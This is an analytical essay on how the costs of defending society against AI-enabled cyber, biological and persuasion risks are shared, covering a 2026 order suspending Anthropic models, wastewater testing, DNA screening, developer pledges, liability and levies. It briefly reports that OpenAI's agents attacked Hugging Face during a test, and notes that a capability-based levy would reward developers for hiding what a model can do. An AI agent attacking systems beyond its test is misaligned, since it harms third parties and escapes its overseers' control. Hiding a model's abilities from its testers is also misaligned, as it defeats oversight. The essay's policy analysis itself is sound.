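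Within two days, security leaders wrote to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, asking them to lift the order. By 16 June more than 100 people had signed the letter, according to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026). Their main argument, as Turner describes it in *Cyber Leaders Warn Anthropic Ban Could Weaken Defenders*, was that the order took powerful tools away from legitimate defenders while adversaries kept improving. Some signatories, such as Joe Levy of Sophos, run security companies, so they had a commercial reason to want the best models back. AI Village, a security group that helped draft the letter, accepts that governments may regulate their companies but objected to how this government had done it.

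Events soon seemed to support the signatories. CAISI dates Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 to 16 June, four days after the order. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* describes how the suspension gave Chinese developers a chance to win customers who had begun to doubt the reliability of American AI. But the order did not cause the release, and GLM-5.2 was well behind the best closed models, so attackers who lost Fable 5 did not get an equal replacement.

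The government had a case too. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, defended putting national security ahead of company revenue (*Anthropic dezactivează cele mai noi modele de IA*, from the Romanian news agency Mediafax, citing Reuters). Two days before the order, Anthropic had asked for stricter oversight, including a power to block models that pose unacceptable risks. It objected that the order used such a power unfairly.

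Anthropic's defence is hard to reconcile with the letter. If GPT-5.5 could do everything that worried the government, the order did little to hinder attackers, but it also did little harm to defenders, who could have switched to GPT-5.5. The signatories must have been thinking of abilities that the other models lacked. Mozilla's experience with Mythos Preview makes that plausible, but without a count of the repairs the suspension delayed or the attacks it prevented, nobody can say which effect was larger.

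The order is also a poor test of whether one developer should hold back. It removed models that were already in use, and it sorted people by nationality, which has little to do with whether they are attackers. Under its terms, a security team at a British hospital lost access and an American criminal would have kept it, though Anthropic then switched the models off for both. Anthropic's own restriction in April gave access to defenders and almost no one else. The signatories had a good argument against cutting off defenders, but it doesn't count against delaying a public release while defenders keep their access.

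Defenders who remember June might reasonably prefer a model that no government or company can switch off. Hugging Face, an AI company, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in the same article says this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging Face also has engineers who can put a new model to work during an attack, and few hospitals do.

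## Can society harden itself against biological and persuasion risks as it can in software?

Once someone writes a software patch, anyone can copy it for almost nothing. Few other defences can be copied so easily. Health services facing a new virus have to detect it, develop tests and medicines, and find enough hospital beds, which can take months or years. With fraud and manipulation, each person has to recognise each new attempt.

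A developer that relies on society to adapt is therefore asking much more of it in biology and persuasion than in software. DeepMind's own examples show how much of that adaptation exists.

### Testing sewage

People who catch a virus often shed it into the sewers, so a laboratory can sometimes find it before anyone sees a doctor. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run a national wastewater testing system since 2020. It covers more than 1,300 sites serving 147 million people, according to The Independent's *CDC studies show value of nationwide wastewater disease surveillance*. State and local health departments do much of the work, mostly with federal money.

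There is good evidence that this testing works for familiar diseases. In one Colorado county, sewage tested positive for measles about a week before doctors confirmed two cases, and officials found five more by tracing contacts. In Oregon, researchers tested stored samples after an outbreak and found measles in sewage from about 10 weeks before the first reported cases. The Oregon study shows only what officials could have known, since nobody tested the samples at the time.

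The tests also have gaps. EIN Presswire's *CDC report notes challenges of using wastewater detection for measles, other viruses* (2026) describes a measles strain they missed that caused 5 to 10 per cent of American cases in 2025. Officials later published an improved procedure, but it helps only where laboratories adopt it.

DeepMind suggested metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and could in theory reveal an unknown virus. Adalja, Cicero and colleagues (2026) explain in *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* that most American programmes use PCR, which finds only the pathogens a laboratory has designed a test for. Metagenomic sequencing costs more and typically takes at least several days, and only a small subset of programmes use it.

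Much of that work depends on CASPER, a coalition that the non-profit SecureBio formed with university laboratories and a national laboratory. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* reports that CASPER was processing samples from twenty cities by the end of October 2025. A later SecureBio update reports that CASPER had supplied most of the sequencing data of this kind in a major public archive. The funders that SecureBio names are mainly philanthropies, along with a medical college and a National Science Foundation programme, and none is an AI developer.

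The method can pick out engineered viruses, at least harmless ones. Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Detecting genetically engineered viruses* describes running 35 billion pairs of sequence fragments through the group's software, which raised 14 alerts. The researchers could quickly dismiss 13, and the other was a known engineered sequence derived from HIV. A person can manage to check 14 alerts, but the test doesn't show how early the system would catch a dangerous virus.

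Detecting an outbreak early only gives people more time to respond. If 1,000 people have a new virus and the number doubles every five days, 4,000 people will have it after ten days and 16,000 after twenty. Responding on day ten instead of day twenty would therefore mean starting with a quarter as many infections, but somebody has to decide to respond. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) imagines laboratories in three large cities finding a virus that differs by 15 per cent from known influenza strains. The data could be ready within 24 hours, yet nobody has settled who would judge whether the finding was contamination or the next pandemic, or who would have the authority to act.

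Meanwhile, the American government is spending less on such warnings. According to Adalja and colleagues, the CDC spent about $360 million a year on genomic surveillance (reading the genes of pathogens to track disease) from 2020 to 2025, mostly from emergency funds. It received $155 million for 2026, and the president requested $70 million for 2027. Like the cuts to CISA, these cuts are hard to describe as developers shifting a cost onto the government, but if nobody pays for the warnings, the people who catch the disease bear the risk.

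### Reporting infections

DeepMind also suggested a private way for people to report nearby infections and track their own risk. Several governments ran phone apps of roughly this kind during the Covid-19 pandemic. A public health agency would probably have to run a new one, because it can check reports and act on them. Phone makers would also have to help protect users' privacy.

How well such a system works depends on how many people use it. If 40 per cent of people had an app that warned them about infected contacts, and users and non-users mixed at random, both people would have the app in only 16 per cent of encounters (0.4 × 0.4). A patch on one hospital's server, by contrast, protects that server whether or not other hospitals install it.

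Official reporting has also weakened in places. Ten states report foodborne illnesses to the CDC's FoodNet programme, but they no longer have to report six of the pathogens, including Listeria, which kills up to 30 per cent of people diagnosed with it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Public health cuts raise risk of deadlier foodborne illness outbreaks, experts say* (2026). Michigan had to move public health staff from other work to deal with more than 7,000 cases of one parasitic illness in 2026. The federal health department disputes that cuts have hindered its response to outbreaks. But a new app would send its reports to health departments that may have no staff free to read them.

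### Screening orders for DNA

Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and someone trying to build a dangerous virus could do the same. Most of the leading companies already screen their orders by comparing each one with the sequences of dangerous pathogens before making the DNA. Staff review the near matches, and some companies also check who the customer is.

Screening orders for dangerous genetic sequences is the closest biology comes to a patch. A company can update its screening software once and apply it to every later order. It may need such updates because AI could help someone design a sequence that does the same harm as a listed one but looks different. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that Australia could pilot AI-informed patches for screening. But a buyer whom one company turns away can try another that doesn't screen, so a few such sellers can undo much of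 the benefit.

The rules on screening DNA orders have gaps. In the United States, a 2024 federal framework made research funding conditional on buying from companies that screen, but it didn't cover customers with private money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Australia had no requirement to screen DNA before sale, according to a 2021 index that Gandhi and colleagues cite. Where companies do screen, they and their customers bear the cost, so biologists pay more for this defence than taxpayers do.

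### Labels and community notes

Labels on AI-made content put more of the work on the industry. Developers have to build watermarks into their models, as Google has done with SynthID, and platforms have to detect them and show the labels. But a scammer can use an open-weight model that adds no watermark. If people come to expect labels on fakes, they may trust an unlabelled fake more than they would have before.

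Provenance tools instead record a genuine photograph's origin and edits. They would help a newspaper prove that its picture is real. They would also help against what Bernardi and colleagues call the "liar's dividend", which lets a politician dismiss real evidence as fake because people know that convincing fakes exist. Readers would still have to look for the record and care whether it was there.

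Community notes would be much harder to run across the whole internet than on X, where the company runs the system and decides how to display the notes. Elsewhere, every website or the makers of web browsers would have to agree to show them. Like open-source maintainers, the volunteers who write and rate the notes would be doing unpaid work that grows as AI produces more material to check. A public note also can't help someone who receives a fraudulent message in private. Bernardi and colleagues list Community Notes among possible defences against election manipulation, but explicitly make no claim about the merits of their examples.

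Public education has a similar weakness. Suppose a scammer deceives 2 in every 1,000 people he contacts, and a campaign halves that rate. If AI lets him contact twice as many people, he deceives as many as before.

Fraud usually requires a payment, which gives institutions one point at which to step in. A bank can delay an unusual payment and call the customer, which protects people who never learned to spot the scam. Political persuasion has no comparable step at which an institution can intervene. Governments can rerun an election, as Bernardi and colleagues report that Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done, but reruns are expensive and come after voters have been misled.

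### Defences that few people have tested

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed such measures in the International AI Safety Report 2026 and concluded that current efforts are "uneven and largely untested". They sorted the measures by the four parts of their definition of resilience.

| Danger | Resist | Absorb | Recover | Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | Stronger logins, finding and fixing flaws | Cutting off infected systems, backup services | Restoring data from offline copies | Incident reporting, incentives for better security |
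| Biological and chemical attacks | DNA screening, customer checks | Early detection, contact tracing, quarantine | Stockpiles of vaccines and medicines | Stronger international agreements |
| AI-made media and manipulation | Media literacy, disclosure | Detecting and labelling content | Corrections and notices to the public | Legal liability for undisclosed fakes |

Most of these measures come from experience with dangers that did not involve AI. Bengio and colleagues consider plans for responding to cyber incidents relatively mature and tools for detecting AI content still nascent. They found little concrete evidence of how well most of the measures work against AI risks. They also cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

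A defence can also fail because of problems in another system it depends on. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work. Similarly, excellent sewage testing would achieve little in a city whose hospitals were already full.

Bengio and colleagues come close to the critics' view on funding. They write that developers bear only some of the potential losses from the risks and have limited incentive and ability to invest in resilience. The benefits of resilience are spread so widely that everyone has a reason to leave the spending to others.

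They call known spending on resilience small compared with investment in AI. Britain's AI Security Institute offered grants totalling up to £4 million for protecting societal systems, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, complicated this comparison by promising $25 billion to several causes, including technical solutions for AI resilience. The total doesn't show how much will go to resilience.

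### Scoring a country

Under Gandhi and colleagues' Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, an assessor chooses measurable indicators of a country's preparedness, gathers data on them from public statistics or questionnaires, and can combine the results into a score or a label such as "high readiness". The indicators fall into three groups. *Vulnerability* covers background conditions such as infant mortality and the number of hospital beds. *Coping capacity* covers what a country can use straight after a shock, such as stockpiled medicines. *Adaptive capacity* covers longer-term measures, including DNA screening.

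Their trial on Australia showed how hard this is. The country had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Australia was in the top tier of one international cybersecurity index, yet only 15 per cent of its government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. Gandhi and colleagues could identify improvements, but without a standard for comparison they couldn't tell whether Australia was resilient enough. Their prototype covers only cyber, chemical and biological attacks, so it doesn't measure how easy a country is to manipulate.

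They suggest that developers could use the results to set safeguards. A developer might make its model refuse more requests in a country with weak cyber defences, and treat the model's cyber abilities as a lower priority where defences are strong.

Setting safeguards according to each user's country could easily protect the wrong people. A criminal in a well-defended country can attack a clinic in a badly defended one, and an infected traveller can carry a virus across a border in a day. The developer would have to consider where victims could be as well as where users are, which for many attacks means setting safeguards for the least prepared country. Stricter refusals in poorly defended countries could also deny a tool to the few security specialists working there.

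The complaint about fairness is strongest in these countries. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but that the share is probably below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Many of the people least able to withstand an AI-assisted attack therefore probably gain little from the models, and their governments have little influence over foreign developers. This is close to the most one-sided case under Fletcher's test of whether people impose similar risks on each other.

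Even a rich country can't control its exposure. Australia builds no frontier models, and in 2024 a faulty update from the American company CrowdStrike cost it more than A$1 billion. A poorer country would have less money for recovery. Capacity scores could be more useful for directing help to poorer countries than for deciding how many safeguards they need.

### Worth having without AI

The reply that societies need these defences anyway is very strong for sewage testing, because measles and influenza spread regardless of AI. Nascimento de Lima, Williams and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Case for Sustaining Wastewater Surveillance Capabilities in the U.S.* that a national system could bring net benefits of nearly $1,500 per person in the first year of a pandemic like Covid-19. The CDC's $360 million a year came to about a dollar per American. If the estimate is roughly right, spending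 at that level would pay for itself even if such a pandemic came only once in a thousand years.

The reply also works well for fraud prevention, since a bank's checks stop the scams that existed before chatbots as well as new ones. Metagenomic sequencing is a little harder to justify this way because it costs more and helps less with everyday diseases, but the risk of natural pandemics is probably reason enough.

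DNA screening is different, because natural outbreaks don't begin with an order to a DNA company. Its value depends on the risk that someone will make a dangerous pathogen, deliberately or by accident. That risk existed before AI, but AI may have increased it. Several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. Developers therefore have some responsibility for the cost of better screening, though it is hard to say how much.

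The reply fails for labels on AI-made content, which nobody would need if the models did not exist.

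## How could developers be made to carry more of the cost?

Developers already carry some of the cost that AI adds to society's defences, but they choose how much and in what form. Governments could make them carry more by requiring them to supply fixes or to delay releases until others have made repairs, by holding them liable for damage, or by charging them a levy.

### What developers have promised

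Anthropic made the earliest pledge in the table below in January, when it promised money to the foundation behind the Python programming language (Willison, 2026). In March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced a joint grant from several companies. In August, Anthropic set up a fund for open-source security that gives out only credits for prepaid use of its own models, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The largest pledge is in OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

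| 2026 | Donor | Value | Form | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Anthropic | $1.5 million | Cash over two years | Python Software Foundation |
| March | Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI | $12.5 million | Cash | Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF |
| April | Anthropic | $4 million | Cash | Alpha-Omega, OpenSSF and the Apache Software Foundation |
| April | Anthropic | Up to $100 million | Credits | Participants in Project Glasswing |
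| August | Anthropic | $35 million | Credits | Groups securing open-source software |
| September | OpenAI | $1 billion | Subsidised access, training and support | Essential services, local governments, small banks, maintainers and others |

The cash totals $18 million, but this may count $2.5 million twice. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* describes the March donors as five groups, so Anthropic's share would be $2.5 million if they gave equal amounts. In April Anthropic reported giving that sum to the same two recipients. If it was the same money, the total is $15.5 million.

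The credits and subsidised services come to about $1.135 billion, more than 60 times the cash. Some of OpenAI's $1 billion will pay for training and hands-on help, but the company doesn't say how much. It wants defenders to use the whole amount within six months, by about March 2027.

The donors have confirmed these promises publicly, and the Linux Foundation, a recipient, confirms Anthropic's April cash donation in *Introducing Project Glasswing*. But the announcements don't show how much of the credit defenders have used or what it cost the developers to provide.

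### Money for other purposes

Raise Us, a $500 million non-profit effort announced in June, helps workers whose jobs AI may change. Its plans include wage insurance, career coaching and incentives for companies to retrain workers, according to Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026). It therefore doesn't belong in this total, although Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* describes it as testing "AI resilience strategies", which sounds like societal hardening.

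Raise Us's funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation (the non-profit that controls OpenAI), Amazon, Microsoft and Bank of America. It hopes to reach $1 billion, and its policy lab will take no corporate money. *One of the Democratic Party's brightest stars is co-founding a group* (Boak, 2026) reports that Raise Us will begin in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. This may be a good use of money, but none of it goes to securing water utilities.

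The OpenAI Foundation's grants are closer to the subject. Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for biological defences, cyber defences, model safety and research on young people. He didn't give the split, but if a quarter went to cyber defence, that would be $32.5 million, roughly twice the cash in the table. He also expected the foundation to invest more than $1 billion across several programmes within a year. This is probably the $1 billion in grants that Beaty (2026) reported in March in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*. It is separate from the company's $1 billion for defenders.

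Anthropic could eventually give much more than any of this. In October it said it would put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund if its stockholders approved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026). Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that the company was valued at nearly $1 trillion earlier in the year. At that valuation, the shares would be worth about $50 billion. But Anthropic named job losses, not security, as a likely focus, and it has yet to explain who will run the fund. Phil Buchanan, head of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but said he would wait for "some evidence of what's actually happening".

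### How far the money goes

Google's donations are the easiest to compare with revenue, because OpenAI and Anthropic were still private companies in October. Google Cloud's revenue was $30.7 billion in the third quarter, or almost $14 million an hour. The cash in the table, from all the donors together, equals about an hour and a quarter of that revenue.

Even so, small sums can matter to a small recipient. Zorz reports that the Apache Software Foundation took in $2,379,402 in 2024, less than 1 per cent of the Linux Foundation's $292 million. Anthropic's $1.5 million equals 63 per cent of that year's income for Apache, whose projects depend on volunteers and sponsors.

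Far more flaws need repair than the number reported to maintainers suggests. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's open-source scanning found another 5,500 by October. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that just over 9,300 patches have been released so far, about 7 per cent of the total. Only 33 organisations supplied data, and Anthropic thinks the real number of flaws is at least five times higher.

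Many of these flaws are presumably in software that belongs to large companies, which can pay for their own repairs. Suppose that only the 5,500 flaws from open-source scanning needed donated money, and that each took three days to fix. That would take one person about 75 years, or $7.5 million at an assumed salary cost of $100,000 a year. The cash could pay for that, but it also has to help with reports from everyone else scanning open-source projects.

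The money seems less likely to be enough for operators. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems. If OpenAI spent its entire $1 billion on them, leaving nothing for banks, power grids or other countries, each would get about $20,000. That is less than the cheapest version of the ten simulated Mythos attacks priced earlier.

Voluntary funding can also stop when profits fall, and it gives developers little reason to take more care, like the flat car insurance premium that Vickrey described. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body of companies and public agencies might be the best long-term home for projects like Glasswing. Such a body could choose recipients more fairly, but it would depend on developers' goodwill unless it could require them to contribute.

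### A legal duty to supply fixes

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers commercial products with digital elements, from smart doorbells to accounting software. Manufacturers have to fix vulnerabilities and supply free security updates for a support period that normally lasts at least five years. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component has to tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written.

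This would help with much of the work that critics complain about. A company that builds curl into its product could no longer leave repairs entirely to Stenberg's team. The Act also puts costs on the makers of pump controllers and similar equipment, who are probably the cheapest cost avoiders for many old flaws. But its main duties begin only in December 2027 and mostly cover products sold from then on, so a utility with a twenty-year-old controller gains little.

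The Act does not make a model developer pay for society's defences. An AI developer that sells a program for people's computers must fix flaws in that program, including in parts taken from other projects, but it has no duty under the Act to fix an unrelated product just because its model found a flaw there or helped someone attack it.

Laws aimed at AI developers mainly regulate the developers' own conduct. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Illinois SB 315 concerns audits of large developers. An audit can reveal that a company is breaking its own safety rules, and the company may have to pay for the audit, but that money doesn't fund defenses elsewhere, such as a new network for a hospital.

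A law could go further and require developers to check their reports, remove duplicates, draft patches and send engineers to operators that cannot install the patches. The GitHub and Microsoft pilot did most of this for six open-source projects. Anthropic (2026) has begun something similar for infrastructure. Its Cyber Mission offers the people who defend power grids, water systems and transport networks on-site engineers, models and research on threats. Anthropic announced the programme in October and conceded that Glasswing had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

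A more general duty of this kind might be affordable. Sending an engineer to each of America's 50,000 community water systems for a week would take about 1,090 working years. At a hypothetical $200,000 per engineer per year, that would cost $218 million, less than a quarter of OpenAI's pledge at face value. It would probably be harder to find a thousand people who understand both security and water pumps than to pay them.

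The law would need to define carefully what triggers the duty. If developers had to fix every flaw they reported, they could save money by not looking for flaws, while criminals kept looking. Basing the duty on the capabilities of the models a developer releases would avoid this incentive. It would also cover more of curl's problem, since most of curl's AI-assisted reports come from people using AI tools, not from the tools' developers.

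Maintainers and utilities would still have to approve each patch, and a poor draft fix could give them more work. The duty on developers would therefore have to include checking the fix as well as writing it.

### Release after repairs

A government could also forbid a developer from releasing a model widely until the owners of important software have fixed the flaws the model can find. Developers have voluntarily adopted a weaker version of this rule. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected defenders while withholding it from general release, and Brockman says in *The Defender's Window* that earlier in 2026 OpenAI began releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders.

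Neither company promised to wait until the repairs were finished. Anthropic said that it needed better safeguards before it could offer models like Mythos to everyone. Since August, it has also sold enterprise customers a service in which Mythos 5 scans their code. They see only its findings and suggested patches, so they can't ask it to write an attack. Anyone writing a rule on release would have to decide whether a service like this counts as a release.

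The American government has already made a developer's release of its models conditional on security work, though not on whether others had patched their systems. According to Platformer, the Commerce Department lifted its June restrictions on Anthropic's models after the company agreed to detect and address the models' security risks. Dean Ball, a policy official at OpenAI, complained that outsiders did not know what Anthropic had promised or whether the same terms would apply to other developers.

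If developers couldn't sell a new model until patches for the affected software were installed, they would have an unusually strong reason to pay for the patches and would care whether they got installed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would earn $100 million a month and that defenders need five months to repair the software. If the developer could cut that to three months by spending $50 million on engineers, it would earn $200 million sooner.

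Deciding when the repairs are finished is difficult. Only 7 per cent of Glasswing's flaws are known to have patches, so a developer waiting for the rest might wait for years. Even if every patch so far had gone to one of the more than 33,000 flaws of high or critical severity, 72 per cent of those would remain unpatched. A single maintainer without time to write a fix could hold up the release, and so could a software company that wanted to hurt a competitor.

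Meanwhile, other developers would continue. In a paper summarised by Zorz, researchers writing for the Association for Computing Machinery doubt that restricting the best security models to trusted users will help, because general-purpose models keep improving. Brockman notes that several companies have released open-weight models with cyber capabilities since OpenAI began its restrictions.

These objections are stronger against an indefinite wait than a short one. A rule could cover only severe flaws in a published list of essential software, and end the wait after 90 days even if the owners had not fixed them. That is shorter than the four to seven months by which open-weight models trail the leaders. The wait would not help defenders if a rival released an equally capable model during those 90 days, so the rule would have to apply to every leading developer in the countries that adopted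 it.

### Liability for harm

Liability makes developers pay for harm after it happens, which is meant to make them more careful beforehand. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It lets people claim compensation for injuries, damaged property or lost data without proving the maker was negligent, if they can show that a defective product caused the harm. Member states must apply the rules to products sold from 9 December 2026.

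Some of this would help the victims of attacks. A manufacturer remains fully liable for a defect even if a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage. But only individuals can claim, so a hospital hit by a cyber-attack could not use the directive to recover its overtime, lost income or repair bill. A patient injured in the attack might have a case, but would have to persuade a court that the model was defective and not merely useful to a criminal.

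In most attacks, proving which model the attacker used would be harder still. A gang that runs an open-weight model on its own machines leaves no records with the developer. Courts have occasionally relaxed the rules when victims could not identify the company that harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken bring claims against its manufacturers according to each one's share of the market. A similar rule for AI would stop developers from escaping liability by arguing that the attacker may have used another company's model. But a developer's share of ordinary customers is a poor guide to its share of attackers, so a careful developer would end up paying for harm caused by a careless one.

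Liability suits accidents caused by a developer's own agents much better than it suits criminal misuse. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, it was clear which company had trained them, and no criminal was involved. If OpenAI had known it would have to pay for the whole clean-up, it would have had a stronger reason to monitor the model during the test.

Ordinary damages may not make developers bear the cost of the worst disasters, because a bankrupt company can't pay them. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases to reflect the catastrophe that the same conduct might have caused. For example, an accident might do $10 million of damage, and the conduct behind it might have had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion loss. The developer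 would then pay $110 million, which is the actual damage plus the $100 million expected loss from the catastrophe.

Weil's proposal would make developers take account of large risks while they can still afford to pay. However, a court would have to estimate the probability of the harm, and experts' estimates differ by large factors. If the court chose one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the extra payment would fall to $10 million. Weil also recommends compulsory insurance, which would at least give insurers a reason to examine developers' precautions. None of this money would arrive before an attack, so a hospital would still have to pay for its new network up front.

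### Who should fund public defence?

A levy would raise money in advance. The government would charge developers each year and spend the proceeds on defences, including those that no developer has a commercial reason to provide. This resembles Shavell's proposed tax on risky activity. According to *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026), the company proposed a tax on itself in June to pay for the jobs that AI destroys, so at least one developer accepts the principle of paying for the side effects of AI. That proposal concerned jobs, though, and the August letter, which Anthropic signed, called for government funding of cyber defence but did not propose a tax on developers.

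The case for using general taxation instead starts with the idea of a public good. One person's use of a public good leaves no less for others, and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. A patch to curl fits this definition well, as does an early warning about a new virus. Markets provide too little of either because people can benefit without paying. Zorz cites a Harvard Business School estimate that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open-source code didn't exist, yet most users of that code never pay for it.

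AI developers are therefore only one of many groups that should contribute. Banks benefit from secure open-source libraries, and so do equipment manufacturers whose profits would suffer if their products became known as insecure. Taxpayers benefit from safe water whether the threat is an AI-assisted gang or a burst pipe.

In a RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) gives governments another reason to spend. He argues that countries competing over AI should judge themselves by net benefit, meaning what is left after subtracting the cost of accidents, misuse and disruption. He says a country that gets advanced AI second but has fewer costly incidents could still overtake the leader in the long period after the breakthrough.

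Suppose one country gains $100 billion a year from AI and loses $60 billion to incidents, while another gains $80 billion and loses $30 billion. The second is $10 billion a year better off. Jackson thinks such incidents may be unavoidable in complicated systems, so he recommends that individuals, companies, and local and national governments prepare for them. He draws on civil defence and American preparations for terrorism after 2001.

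Jackson makes a good argument for building defences, but it doesn't establish whom a government should charge for them. He says he sets aside most questions about who within a country receives the benefits and who bears the costs. A country could have a large net benefit while its developers collected the gains and its hospitals suffered the losses. Classing defences as a public good doesn't settle the question either, because a government can fund a public good with any tax.

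Zaremba's comparison with fire and electricity supports dividing the cost between the public and developers. Cities built hydrants and employed firefighters, usually at public expense, but builders also had to use fire-resistant materials, and electrical companies had to insulate their wires. Without the requirements on builders, cities would have needed many more fire engines.

A levy's effect on developers would depend on how the government calculated it. Britain's economic crime levy, which began in 2022 and pays for work against money laundering, charged regulated businesses a fixed amount based on their size. At first the largest paid £250,000 a year and the smallest paid nothing. A levy like this is simple to collect and spares small firms, but a careless bank pays as much as a careful one of the same size.

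An AI levy could instead vary with how dangerous each model is. A public body like AISI could test a model's ability to carry out attacks, and the charge could rise with that ability and fall when the developer restricts access. This would reward developers for limiting dangerous models to vetted defenders. It would also reward them for hiding what a model can do, so the testers would need full access and enough time to find out.

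A badly designed levy could do harm. A charge on every use of a model would make each scan of a hospital's code more expensive. A complicated levy would favour large firms, which can afford accountants and lawyers, over a university laboratory or a new company. Exempting defensive work and small developers would help with both problems, but firms would then have a reason to describe ordinary work as defensive.

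Foreign developers of open-weight models are harder to charge. Z.ai gives away GLM-5.3's weights, so a levy on sales would raise nothing when someone downloads them, and an American or British tax office could do little to collect from a Chinese company with few assets in the country. A government could charge the cloud companies that host such models, but not a criminal who runs one on his own machine. Taxpayers or domestic developers would have to pay for defences against that danger, and charging domestic developers would mean making them pay for a competitor's release.
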